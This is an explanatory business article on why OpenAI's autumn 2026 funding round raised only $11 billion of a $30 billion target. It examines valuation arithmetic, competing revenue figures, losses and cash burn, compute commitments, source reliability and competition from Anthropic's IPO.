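# Why OpenAI's November 2026 funding round was hard to close

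## What OpenAI tried to raise, and what it got

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its shares do not trade on any stock exchange, so it raises money from shareholders through funding rounds, in which it sells new shares to investors it chooses. In September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November 6 it had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had cut its target to about $20 billion. On December 1, according to press reports, it was still looking for the rest.

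Eleven billion dollars would be an enormous round for almost any other private company, but it was far less than OpenAI had planned to raise, and it came only months after the company had raised $122 billion. Reporters and investors have pointed to OpenAI's finances, its rival Anthropic, a fall in AI stocks and ordinary haggling over terms. Any explanation has to fit the dates and figures, which take some care to establish because nearly all of them come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and a few other newsrooms.

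### How a large private round works

Every investor in a round pays the same price per share. The company usually settles that price with one or two lead investors, large funds that take a big part of the round themselves. People in the trade rarely quote the share price. They quote the valuation, which is the share price multiplied by all the company's shares. A pre-money valuation leaves out the cash that the round brings in, and a post-money valuation includes it:

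post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so the company was valued at $730 billion before the round. The new investors' combined stake was the money raised divided by the post-money valuation, or about 14%.

Investors first hold non-binding talks with the company. Those who want to continue make a commitment, which is a promise to invest a stated sum. In OpenAI's 2024 round, prospective investors had to commit at least $250 million before they could see the company's financial documents, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the business news site Capital Brief. Apple took part in talks for that round but did not invest.

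Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into the March 2026 round, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). More than a quarter of the largest round in the company's history might therefore arrive later or not at all.

The company then fixes allocations, the share of the round that each investor takes. It scales investors back if they ask for more than is on offer, and the allocations add up to less than the target if they ask for less. The company can hold a first close, when the investors who are ready pay in, and let others join at later closes, normally at the same price. A first close gives the company cash and shows hesitant investors that others have gone ahead. It also makes the price awkward to lower afterwards, since those who have already paid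 would object if latecomers paid less.

OpenAI found too few buyers, so within six weeks it lowered the price, settled for less money and kept the round open longer.

OpenAI pitched its autumn round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, according to a CNBC report summarized in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) on the technology site The Next Web. An IPO could raise more money from a much wider public, but it also obliges the company to publish its accounts and exposes its valuation to daily trading. A private sale is quicker, needs the agreement of only a small group, and can supply cash until the company decides the time is right to list. A private round shortly before a listing also sets a recent price against which buyers of the public shares will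 measure the offer.

### The March round and the postponed listing

OpenAI announced the March round in a blog post on March 31. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank supplied most of it. Bloomberg Law reported $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, which with Amazon's $50 billion makes $110 billion of the $122 billion. OpenAI described the total as committed capital, and Quartz's *OpenAI just closed the biggest funding round in Silicon Valley history* (2026) also used the word "committed". Quartz noted that people then expected the IPO later that year.

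On June 8 OpenAI said that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement that American regulators require before an IPO. The company said that it had not decided on timing and that the filing gave it the option of going public sooner.

On August 19 the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees at an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the remark. *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026), which also drew on the CNBC report, says that Friar left open a 2026 debut if the business kept accelerating. Later accounts nevertheless often treat her remark as the moment when OpenAI put the listing off. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Friar played down the IPO as "another fundraise" and said that the March money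 gave OpenAI flexibility over when to hold it.

Three weeks later, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026. "I would say not 2026," he told *Fortune* on September 11, citing the work that remained on AI safety. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation and wrote that the listing might come in 2027 or later. Going public was one of the two events that would release Amazon's conditional $35 billion, so the delay meant that an IPO could not release that money before 2027.

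### From a $30 billion target to an $11 billion payment

Bloomberg reported on September 29 that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The company was still pitching that valuation to investors in October.

On October 22, CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $150 billion less than before. Bloomberg reported the same valuation. The size of the round was still under discussion. CNBC also reported that OpenAI had told investors it wanted signatures by the end of the following week, which made Friday, October 30, the deadline.

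By that Friday, investors had committed about $11 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, summarizes the Journal's report. OpenAI now aimed to raise $20 billion in total and had told shareholders that it would seek the rest in the coming weeks from wealthy individuals and family offices (firms that manage rich families' money). The Financial Times also reported the lower target of about $20 billion.

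Other outlets then repeated the story. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, retold it for Futurism on Monday, November 2, and dated the Journal's report to that day. The report was older, because Kommersant had published its summary at 6:55 on Saturday morning in Moscow, which was still Friday, October 30, in New York.

On November 3 the French technology site Clubic published Nicolas Guyot's article on why OpenAI was struggling to complete its round. *Coup de froid pour OpenAI* (Guyot, 2026) put the commitments at $11 billion of the $30 billion first sought, and added that OpenAI was having to court the very rich while Anthropic, growing much faster, prepared its own IPO. The Journal had reported all of this four days earlier. Guyot also used the French conditional (*n'auraient réuni que*, "are said to have gathered only"), which French journalists use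 for claims they have not confirmed themselves. The article is best read as repeating the Journal's figure, not independently confirming it. Guyot had already described OpenAI's lowered ambitions in *OpenAI réclame encore 30 milliards de dollars* (Guyot, 2026) on October 23, the day after the price cut.

Bloomberg's sources said that investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI on Friday, November 6, and that up to $9 billion more could follow over the coming weeks, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The full amount would meet the reduced target of $20 billion. Reuters, citing its own source, described the payment as the initial part of the round in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The payment was therefore a first close, as explained above, and Clubic's headline on November 7, *OpenAI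 achève sa dernière levée de fonds dans la difficulté* (Rahmoune, 2026), was premature in saying that OpenAI had completed its round with difficulty.

OpenAI fell much further short of its fundraising targets than of its target price. The $11 billion it raised was 37% of the first target and 55% of the second. The share price was 11% below what OpenAI had asked for in September and 47% above what investors had paid in March.

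The total also did not grow between October 30 and November 6. Investors had promised about $11 billion by the deadline, and a week later they paid $11 billion. News stories reported the same money twice, first as raised and then as received, which could make it look like two successes or two disappointments. The rounded figures suggest that investors kept their promises and that no large investor joined in the meantime, though rounding could hide a change of a few hundred million dollars. A week is also a short time to find new investors, so the flat total is weak evidence of what the later closes would bring.

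### Whether $1.25 trillion includes the new money

Most accounts don't say whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money, but CNBC reported on October 22 that it does not. Dina's October article repeats this and adds that March's $852 billion valuation did include the money raised in that round. The November figure is therefore pre-money, according to one newsroom's sources, and the Bloomberg and Reuters reports of November 6 don't contradict this.

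The 47% rise compares the March post-money valuation ($852 billion) with the November pre-money valuation ($1.25 trillion), which is the right comparison for anyone who bought in March. The March investors paid a share price of $852 billion divided by the number of shares after that round. If OpenAI issued no shares between the two rounds, the November investors paid $1.25 trillion divided by the same number, so the share price rose by a factor of 1,250/852, or 47%. Comparing the two pre-money valuations ($730 billion and $1.25 trillion) gives a rise of 71%, but part of that is the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. The 47% is approximate. New stock for employees would lower it, and it would be somewhat higher if Amazon has yet to receive the shares for its conditional $35 billion.

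If CNBC's sources were wrong and the $1.25 trillion valuation included a full $20 billion of new money, the rise since March would be 44%. Whether the valuation includes the new money matters little here because the round was small relative to the company's value, as the comparison with OpenAI's earlier rounds shows. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives the amounts and valuations for the first three rows; the stakes and the last valuation are calculated from the other figures.

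| Round | New money | Post-money valuation | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| November 6, 2026 (first close) | $11 billion | $1,261 billion | 0.9% |

Even the full $30 billion at the original price would have sold only about 2% of OpenAI.

It is less clear whether the $1.4 trillion valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it included the $30 billion that OpenAI hoped to raise, then OpenAI first sought a pre-money valuation of $1.37 trillion, and the cut was 9% instead of 11%.

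### How far the unnamed sources can be relied on

OpenAI has spoken on the record about the March round, the June filing and its decision not to list in 2026. It declined to comment to Bloomberg on the autumn round in October, and the figures for that round come from people whom the reporters did not name. Such anonymity is routine in coverage of private deals, where the participants have usually agreed to keep the terms confidential. Reporters know who their sources are and can judge whether they would know the figures, but readers have no way to check this and must allow for the likelihood that a source has a stake in the outcome. An investor who has signed benefits if others follow, while one who is still bargaining benefits if the round looks weak, and either may choose when to pass on a correct figure to suit their own interests.

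Altman said publicly in September that the listing would not come in 2026, which supported what CNBC's two sources had said about the August staff meeting. The reports of October 22 were right about the $1.25 trillion valuation but not about OpenAI being close to raising up to $30 billion. Eight days later, it had commitments for little more than a third of that. The sources may have described the talks honestly, and "up to" left room for a smaller sum. Still, a forecast from inside a negotiation deserves less trust than a report that money has been paid.

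By that standard, the $11 billion is among the firmest figures available. The Journal reported it as commitments on October 30, Bloomberg reported it as a completed transfer on November 6, and Reuters confirmed it the same day from its own source. Some of the same people may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so these may not be three separate confirmations. For the October price cut, the Financial Times cited documents it had seen, which are harder to slant than a conversation.

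Retellings also introduced errors. Besides Tangermann's date and Rahmoune's headline, the body of Deutscher's article gives the valuation as $1.25 billion, though its headline correctly gives $1.25 trillion. Sources disagree more substantially about the starting price. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had initially sought $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported $1.4 trillion. OpenAI may have floated the higher figure in early conversations and dropped it before the formal pitch, or the investors may have rounded up from memory. The $1.4 trillion figure is better supported, since two newsrooms reported it and one of them relied on documents. If the investors were right, though, the final valuation was 17% below the initial asking price instead of 11%.

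## The view that OpenAI's finances did not support the price

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that investors studied OpenAI's finances and decided the shares were too expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, the company lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. It had also promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. In early October, during the round, it emerged that OpenAI's investor documents gave a revenue figure almost $20 billion lower than the one most people had in mind.

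Around the start of December, investors complained to the Financial Times that they could see too little of OpenAI's underlying finances, and they worried about how fast it was using up cash, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), Futurism's summary of the newspaper's report. One adviser to wealthy investors told the newspaper that none of their clients wanted to take part. This remark deserves more weight than a single adviser's view normally would, because OpenAI was by then counting on wealthy people for the rest of the round.

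Guyot wrote on October 23 that hesitant investors had forced OpenAI to lower its ambitions. According to *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, OpenAI reduced its target because some investors had cut their allocations.

### Two revenue figures for the same month

On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with its financial backers. In late September other media had reported about $70 billion, also based on information that OpenAI had given investors, according to an Agence France-Presse story in Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. CNBC put the higher figure at $68 billion.

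The same day, Reuters reported the lower number from its own source, who put OpenAI's annualized revenue for September at "almost $50 billion". The Utah news site KSL carried the Reuters story as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Companies often multiply a single month's revenue by 12, so "almost $50 billion" means that OpenAI took in roughly $4 billion in September. The company has never had $50 billion of sales in a year. Рождественская (2026), in *FT*, made the easy but large mistake of treating the number in Kommersant as a forecast of a whole year's revenue.

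According to Reuters, the higher figure was also for September. OpenAI had told investors at a separate event that its rate for that month was approaching $70 billion. OpenAI had counted the same month's business in two ways, so its sales did not drop by $20 billion, although Landymore's December article calls the change a "plummet".

### What OpenAI counted differently

The difference comes from sales made through another company, such as a cloud provider that offers OpenAI's models alongside its own services. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained the two methods for Axios with help from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Under the gross method, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic uses, the AI company records all $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut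 as an expense. Under the net method, which OpenAI uses for certain partner sales, the AI company records only its own share as revenue.

American accounting rules allow both. McKenna says the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two results can differ. A company sells $40 of services directly and another $30 through a partner, which keeps $20 and passes on $10.

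| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $40 | $40 |
| Sales through the partner | $30 | $10 |
| Revenue | $70 | $50 |
| Partner's cut, entered as an expense | $20 | none |
| Left to pay for everything else | $50 | $50 |

The company has $50 to spend either way, and its profit or loss is the same. Only the top line changes.

OpenAI's ordinary accounts use the net method, but Mills's sources said that investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI "grossed up" its revenue to $70 billion. Reuters' source gave the same reason but said that the discrepancy "mainly" arose this way, so there may be other differences.

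The explanation is plausible, but the gap is surprisingly large. It equals sales through partners multiplied by the average share that partners keep. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than OpenAI's entire revenue on either method. Even if all $70 billion had come through partners, they would have had to keep 29% of it on average. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, and if they buy directly, partners must keep at least 44% of the remaining sales.

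So either the partners keep much more than an ordinary sales commission, or the $70 billion included something else. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft may account for part of it. Microsoft sold OpenAI's technology to its own cloud customers and paid OpenAI a share of the proceeds, according to Ynetnews' April analysis, *Cracks in the AI empire*. The two companies revised the contract that month and ended those payments. If the $70 billion included Microsoft sales from which OpenAI no longer received anything, investors had good reason to disregard that part. No news report has given a breakdown, and an investor without one could not check how the figure was grossed up.

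### What the correction did to the price

Investors often judge the price of a fast-growing company by its revenue multiple, the valuation divided by annualized revenue. OpenAI's asking price looked quite different once the revenue figure changed.

| Valuation | Multiple of $70 billion (gross) | Multiple of $50 billion (net) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion (September) | 20 | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion (from October 22) | 18 | 25 |

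An investor who had accepted 20 times revenue as fair in September would have offered $1 trillion after learning that revenue was $50 billion. OpenAI lowered its price to $1.25 trillion, a little over a third of the way to that amount. Because the revenue figure had fallen by about 29% and the price by only 11%, investors who signed at the lower price paid 25 times reported revenue, up from the 20 times implied by the September figures.

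This is the doubters' best argument about the price, but it depends on investors having relied on the $70 billion figure. Professional buyers of large stakes usually examine more than the headline number. OpenAI officials gave the lower figure, $50 billion, in a presentation to prospective investors, according to the CNBC source cited by Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Anyone who committed money by the October 30 deadline could have known it. For an investor who worked from net revenue, the price had always been 28 times revenue, and the October cut lowered it.

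The November price was also a lower multiple of revenue than investors had paid in the spring. In April, City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at just over $25 billion, which made the March valuation of $852 billion about 34 times revenue. But multiples usually fall as a company grows, because less of its growth is still to come, so the lower multiple in November does not prove that the buyers got a bargain.

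The March price may have been a poor guide for ordinary investors. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of that round's $122 billion, and both sell computing services or chips to OpenAI. A supplier that pays a high price for its customer's shares can expect some of the money back as sales, while a fund that sells nothing to OpenAI can gain only from the shares. City AM compared such deals to the circular advertising arrangements of the dot-com era, but noted that defenders regard them as legitimate financing of a customer the suppliers believe in. Ross Gerber, who runs the investment firm Gerber Kawasaki, told the paper in April that companies hoping to list at $800 billion might be worth only $400 billion.

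Annualized revenue also makes a fast-growing company look better, because it treats the latest month as typical of a whole year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, which made the $1.25 trillion price 31 times revenue. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, the last complete year, and the price was 96 times that. The oil company Saudi Aramco listed in 2019 at about five times its revenue, according to City AM. Aramco was a mature and very profitable business, so nobody would expect the two companies to have the same multiple. But if OpenAI's multiple fell to five, the company would need $250 billion of annual revenue to be worth the November price.

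### The losses, and how long the new money would last

OpenAI's operating loss, the amount by which its operating costs exceed its revenue, was $13.5 billion in the third quarter, according to the Financial Times report that Landymore summarized in December. Three weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported a smaller adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) attributes these figures to documents that the Journal's reporter Berber Jin saw.

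Adjustments probably account for the difference. Companies that publish adjusted results usually leave out the cost of paying employees in shares, and sometimes other items. Neither newspaper's figures come with a public list of what OpenAI left out. Retellings can also omit the distinction. For example, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gave the $10.9 billion as an operating loss without mentioning any adjustment.

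The Journal's figures are more useful for following the trend because they cover two quarters on the same basis. The adjusted loss improved as a share of revenue, falling from 150% to 109%, but it still grew by $0.8 billion while revenue grew by $3.3 billion, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. Adjusted costs must therefore have risen by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, or about $1.24 for every extra dollar of revenue.

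Some of that spending may pay off later, because OpenAI trains models before it can sell them, but an investor deciding in November could not tell how much. Price competition was another worry. 金融界 reported that the going price of AI output was about $0.59 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for usage), down 35% since late June. The article does not explain how the price was measured, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but Bloomberg also named "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recent growth.

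OpenAI was losing $13.5 billion a quarter, or $4.5 billion a month. At that rate, the $11 billion that arrived on November 6 would cover 2.4 months of losses, the reduced target of $20 billion would cover 4.4 months, and the original target of $30 billion would have covered 6.7 months.

These periods are how long the round's money alone would last, and OpenAI was further than that from running out of cash. Excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion, investors had committed $87 billion in March. If all of it arrived, it would cover another 19 months at the same rate.

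An operating loss is also only a rough guide to cash burn, the cash that a company uses up beyond what it takes in. Shares given to employees count as a cost but use no cash, so they make cash burn smaller than the loss. Buying servers makes it larger at first, because the company pays at once but the accounts spread the cost over several years. Cash burn is also smaller when suppliers wait for payment or customers pay for a year's subscription in advance.

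Zitron (2026), who had seen OpenAI's audited accounts, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $34 billion that year. Subtracting revenue of about $13 billion leaves the $21 billion loss that TechSpot reported. Zitron puts the total loss at $38.5 billion, so about $17.5 billion must have come from items outside the running of the business. Cash burn was much smaller than either loss, at $8.5 billion, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, published on the small site Auton AI News.

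Cash burn in 2025 was thus about 40% of the operating loss. The table's last column applies that ratio to the third quarter of 2026.

| New money | Months at the $13.5 billion operating loss | Months at the $10.9 billion adjusted loss | Months if cash burn is 40% of the operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6 |
| $20 billion | 4.4 | 5.5 | 11 |
| $30 billion | 6.7 | 8.3 | 17 |

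The 2025 ratio may no longer have held, and OpenAI's own projections suggest that it would not last. Blake cites a Financial Times report that the company expected to use up about $278 billion of cash from 2026 through 2030. That averages $4.6 billion a month, almost exactly the third-quarter rate of operating loss. The projection is nearly twice the $143 billion that Deutsche Bank estimated for 2024 through 2029, as quoted by City AM in April, though the periods differ.

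These figures pointed to a risk for anyone buying shares in November: OpenAI might have to keep selling more, reducing the fraction of the company that existing shareholders owned. If OpenAI raised the whole $278 billion by selling shares at the November price, earlier investors' stakes would shrink by about 18%. At half that price, they would shrink by about 31%. OpenAI could borrow some of the money instead, but it would then have to repay lenders before shareholders received anything.

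### The promises to buy computing power

Much of OpenAI's future spending is already under contract. According to Deutscher, The Information, a technology news site, reported in July that the company had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers. That is about 13 years of revenue at September's rate and 22 times the most OpenAI had hoped to raise in the autumn.

Ynetnews reported in April that the deals Altman signed in 2025 had created $600 billion of future spending commitments. City AM counted more than $1.15 trillion of infrastructure deals with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and said OpenAI itself projected spending $600 billion on computing through 2030. A deal's announced value can include later years and purchases the customer may still cancel, so the larger total does not necessarily contradict the smaller ones. If the projected $600 billion covers the five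 years from 2026, it averages $120 billion a year, more than twice September's annualized revenue.

Contracts like these behave as fixed costs, because a company that has signed for years of computing power must pay for it, or pay to get out, even when sales disappoint. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told City AM that if OpenAI's growth did not pick up, the contracts would become "the most expensive fixed-cost bet in technology history". If growth did pick up, they would give OpenAI capacity that its competitors might lack. Investors' view of the price therefore depended heavily on the sales they expected.

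OpenAI had already fallen short on sales once that year. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed several internal targets, and both Ynetnews and City AM summarized the findings:

- ChatGPT had not reached 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025.
- ChatGPT's revenue for 2025 had come in below plan.
- OpenAI had then missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, partly because it had lost business customers and programmers to Anthropic.

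Ynetnews added that many users were leaving ChatGPT and that Google's Gemini was growing quickly. City AM reported that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites and similar services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5%.

The Journal reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told other executives that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Friar and Altman replied jointly that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can" and called any suggestion of a split "ridiculous". Their reply did not address whether OpenAI could afford the contracts.

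Still, these events came several months before the autumn round. Investors had known about the missed targets since April, yet OpenAI found buyers for $11 billion of shares at a price 47% above March's. The April reports can explain why some investors were already wary in September, but not, by themselves, why demand fell short between September and November.

### The complaint about opaque accounts

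OpenAI publishes no regular accounts, and the registration statement it submitted in June remains confidential. Investors in the round saw financial documents, but OpenAI selected the figures, and outsiders could not compare them with a public filing. In October, buyers of private shares were commonly in this position, but it became harder to accept when Anthropic made its own accounts public on November 2.

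For 2025, an investor could read that OpenAI had lost $38.5 billion, lost $21 billion or used up $8.5 billion, and each figure was correct for what it measured. Similarly, the third-quarter loss was $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion, and September's revenue was running at almost $50 billion or almost $70 billion a year, depending on the measure. Investors could quickly reconcile these figures if they had the full accounts, but otherwise they had to trust someone else's explanation.

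Friar, the finance chief, told executives and the board that OpenAI needed better internal controls and did not yet meet the reporting standards required of a public company, according to Ynetnews' summary of the Journal's April report. Those standards are meant to make a company's figures complete and consistent from quarter to quarter. Because Friar was responsible for OpenAI's figures, her warning would reasonably make an investor more careful about them, and the October correction was consistent with that warning.

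None of this implies that OpenAI misled anyone. Mills reported that both companies' methods comply with the accounting rules, and it is not unusual for a company to give investors a comparison they asked for. The difficulty was in the presentation, because most people heard the grossed-up figure first and read the explanation later in newspapers. Investors who then wondered what else they might have misunderstood could ask for a lower price, invest less, or wait for the public filing.

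### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the October report by saying it still expected to reach $70 billion in revenue that year, according to Рождественская's Kommersant article, which cites Bloomberg. Semafor covered the response the next morning in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026). The $70 billion must be an annualized rate by December, because the company's sales for the first nine months came to about $22 billion, and a yearly total of $70 billion would have required about $48 billion in the last three.

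Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a fuller defense at a Wall Street Journal technology conference in Napa, California, on November 4. He conceded that the company had a slow first half. Deutscher reported that, by Brockman's account, growth began to accelerate after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, and that its coding tools and the office product ChatGPT Work contributed. Brockman also said that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from business customers and that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

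Six days later, OpenAI gave investors results that supported this account. Third-quarter revenue had risen nearly 50% to $10 billion, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported, after growing 18% in the second quarter. Revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times.

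In October, Wheatley reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 77% during the third quarter alone. In November, on the same site, Deutscher described the 77% as growth over a year. Wheatley's version must be right, because growth of 77% over a year would put annualized revenue in September 2025 at about $28 billion, yet Reuters reported that OpenAI began 2026 at only $20 billion. If the 77% covers three months, annualized revenue was about $27 billion or $28 billion in June, which agrees well with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. The third-quarter total fits too, since monthly revenue that rose steadily by 77% over the quarter, to $4 billion in September, would add up to almost exactly $10 billion.

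The agreement among these numbers also supports the revenue correction. They came from different reports over five weeks, and they all imply a net rate of just under $50 billion in September, so the lower figure is credible whatever doubts investors had about the $70 billion.

Brockman's claim about business customers also appears correct, though the majority was smaller than "most" might suggest. In *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that Friar told investors that business sales had doubled from the second quarter to the third, consumer sales had grown by 20%, and each now brought in half of revenue. Those growth rates imply that business sales rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, half of the $10 billion total. Since business sales were growing much faster, they probably exceeded half of revenue by the time Brockman spoke.

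In the presentation, Friar also answered some of the April reports. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so it had passed its target of 1 billion, though late. More than 100 million people paid for subscriptions. Friar said that the old Microsoft contract had held OpenAI back and that selling through other cloud companies would help a great deal in 2027. If so, partner sales will make up more of the business, and the gap between gross and net revenue may well widen.

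On November 10, investors who feared that OpenAI's sales had stalled learned that sales were still growing, but also that the company's adjusted loss had grown again. Three weeks later, OpenAI was still looking for up to $9 billion, which suggests that slow sales had not been the main obstacle, or that good news about sales was no longer enough to persuade investors.

In early December, amid reports that growth had stalled again, OpenAI's president, Brockman, chose "time-discounted revenue" as the company's new guiding measure, according to a memo reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Discounting for time means counting a dollar due later as worth less than a dollar now, so the phrase suggests that OpenAI wanted sales sooner. Faster sales would help justify the price, but in the third quarter they had not been enough to reduce the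 loss.

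## The view that Anthropic drew the money away

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was preparing to sell shares while OpenAI was looking for buyers. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised more than ten times what OpenAI had received two weeks earlier. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", according to Landymore.

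Anthropic could have hurt OpenAI's round in two ways. Investors with limited cash may have held some back for Anthropic, whose shares they could soon sell on an exchange, while OpenAI's would not trade before 2027. Or they may have compared the two companies' accounts and decided that OpenAI was asking too much. The shortage of cash should have eased once Anthropic's share sale was over, but an unfavorable comparison would last until OpenAI cut its price or improved its results.

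### What Anthropic's filing disclosed

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1, a week before OpenAI did the same. It published the document on October 26 with accounts up to June 30, and added third-quarter results on November 2. An auditor checks the annual accounts in such a filing but normally not the quarterly ones. The company is legally liable for both, which makes them more reliable than anything OpenAI had shown its investors in private.

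The figures in the table come from Williams (2026), *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*; Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*; and newspaper reports of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's first-quarter operating loss is calculated from the nine-month loss of $1.26 billion in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and OpenAI's first-quarter revenue is calculated from its 18% growth in the second quarter.

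| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $974 million profit | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss | $10.0 billion |

OpenAI was larger than Anthropic in the first quarter but 42% smaller in the second. Accounting explains part of the difference, as described below, but it cannot account for such a fast reversal.

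Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter because it bought about $5 billion of computing power on expensive short-term contracts and recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI's operating loss for the same quarter was 24 times Anthropic's. Landymore, citing the Financial Times, noted that it also exceeded Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

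Anthropic's profit was 15% of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, while OpenAI's adjusted loss was 109% of revenue. The two companies may adjust their figures slightly differently, but no plausible difference in method would explain that gap.

About $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year was an accounting adjustment. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with its valuation. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that the business itself generated about $3.45 billion in cash in the first half of the year after paying for equipment.

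The filing also gave investors reasons for caution about Anthropic. The company had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, compared with the $665 billion reported for OpenAI in July. At third-quarter rates, those sums were about 13 years of revenue for Anthropic and 17 for OpenAI, so both companies were counting on much higher sales. Anthropic's quarterly growth had also slowed from 144% to 47%, slightly below OpenAI's nearly 50%. Investors in November could therefore still prefer Anthropic for its larger size and far smaller losses, but no longer for faster growth.

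### The $1.5 trillion price and the sum raised

Before the sale, Tully put the expected valuation at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) gave a range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion and put the amount Anthropic wanted to raise at about $100 billion. On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

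Press accounts treated Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share as both a disappointment and a triumph. The Financial Times stressed that the price valued the company well below the $2 trillion first expected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). Yet $83 was above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had proposed to investors (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That range implied a valuation of only about $1.3 to $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had evidently lowered its expectations before the formal offer and then met more demand than it had planned for.

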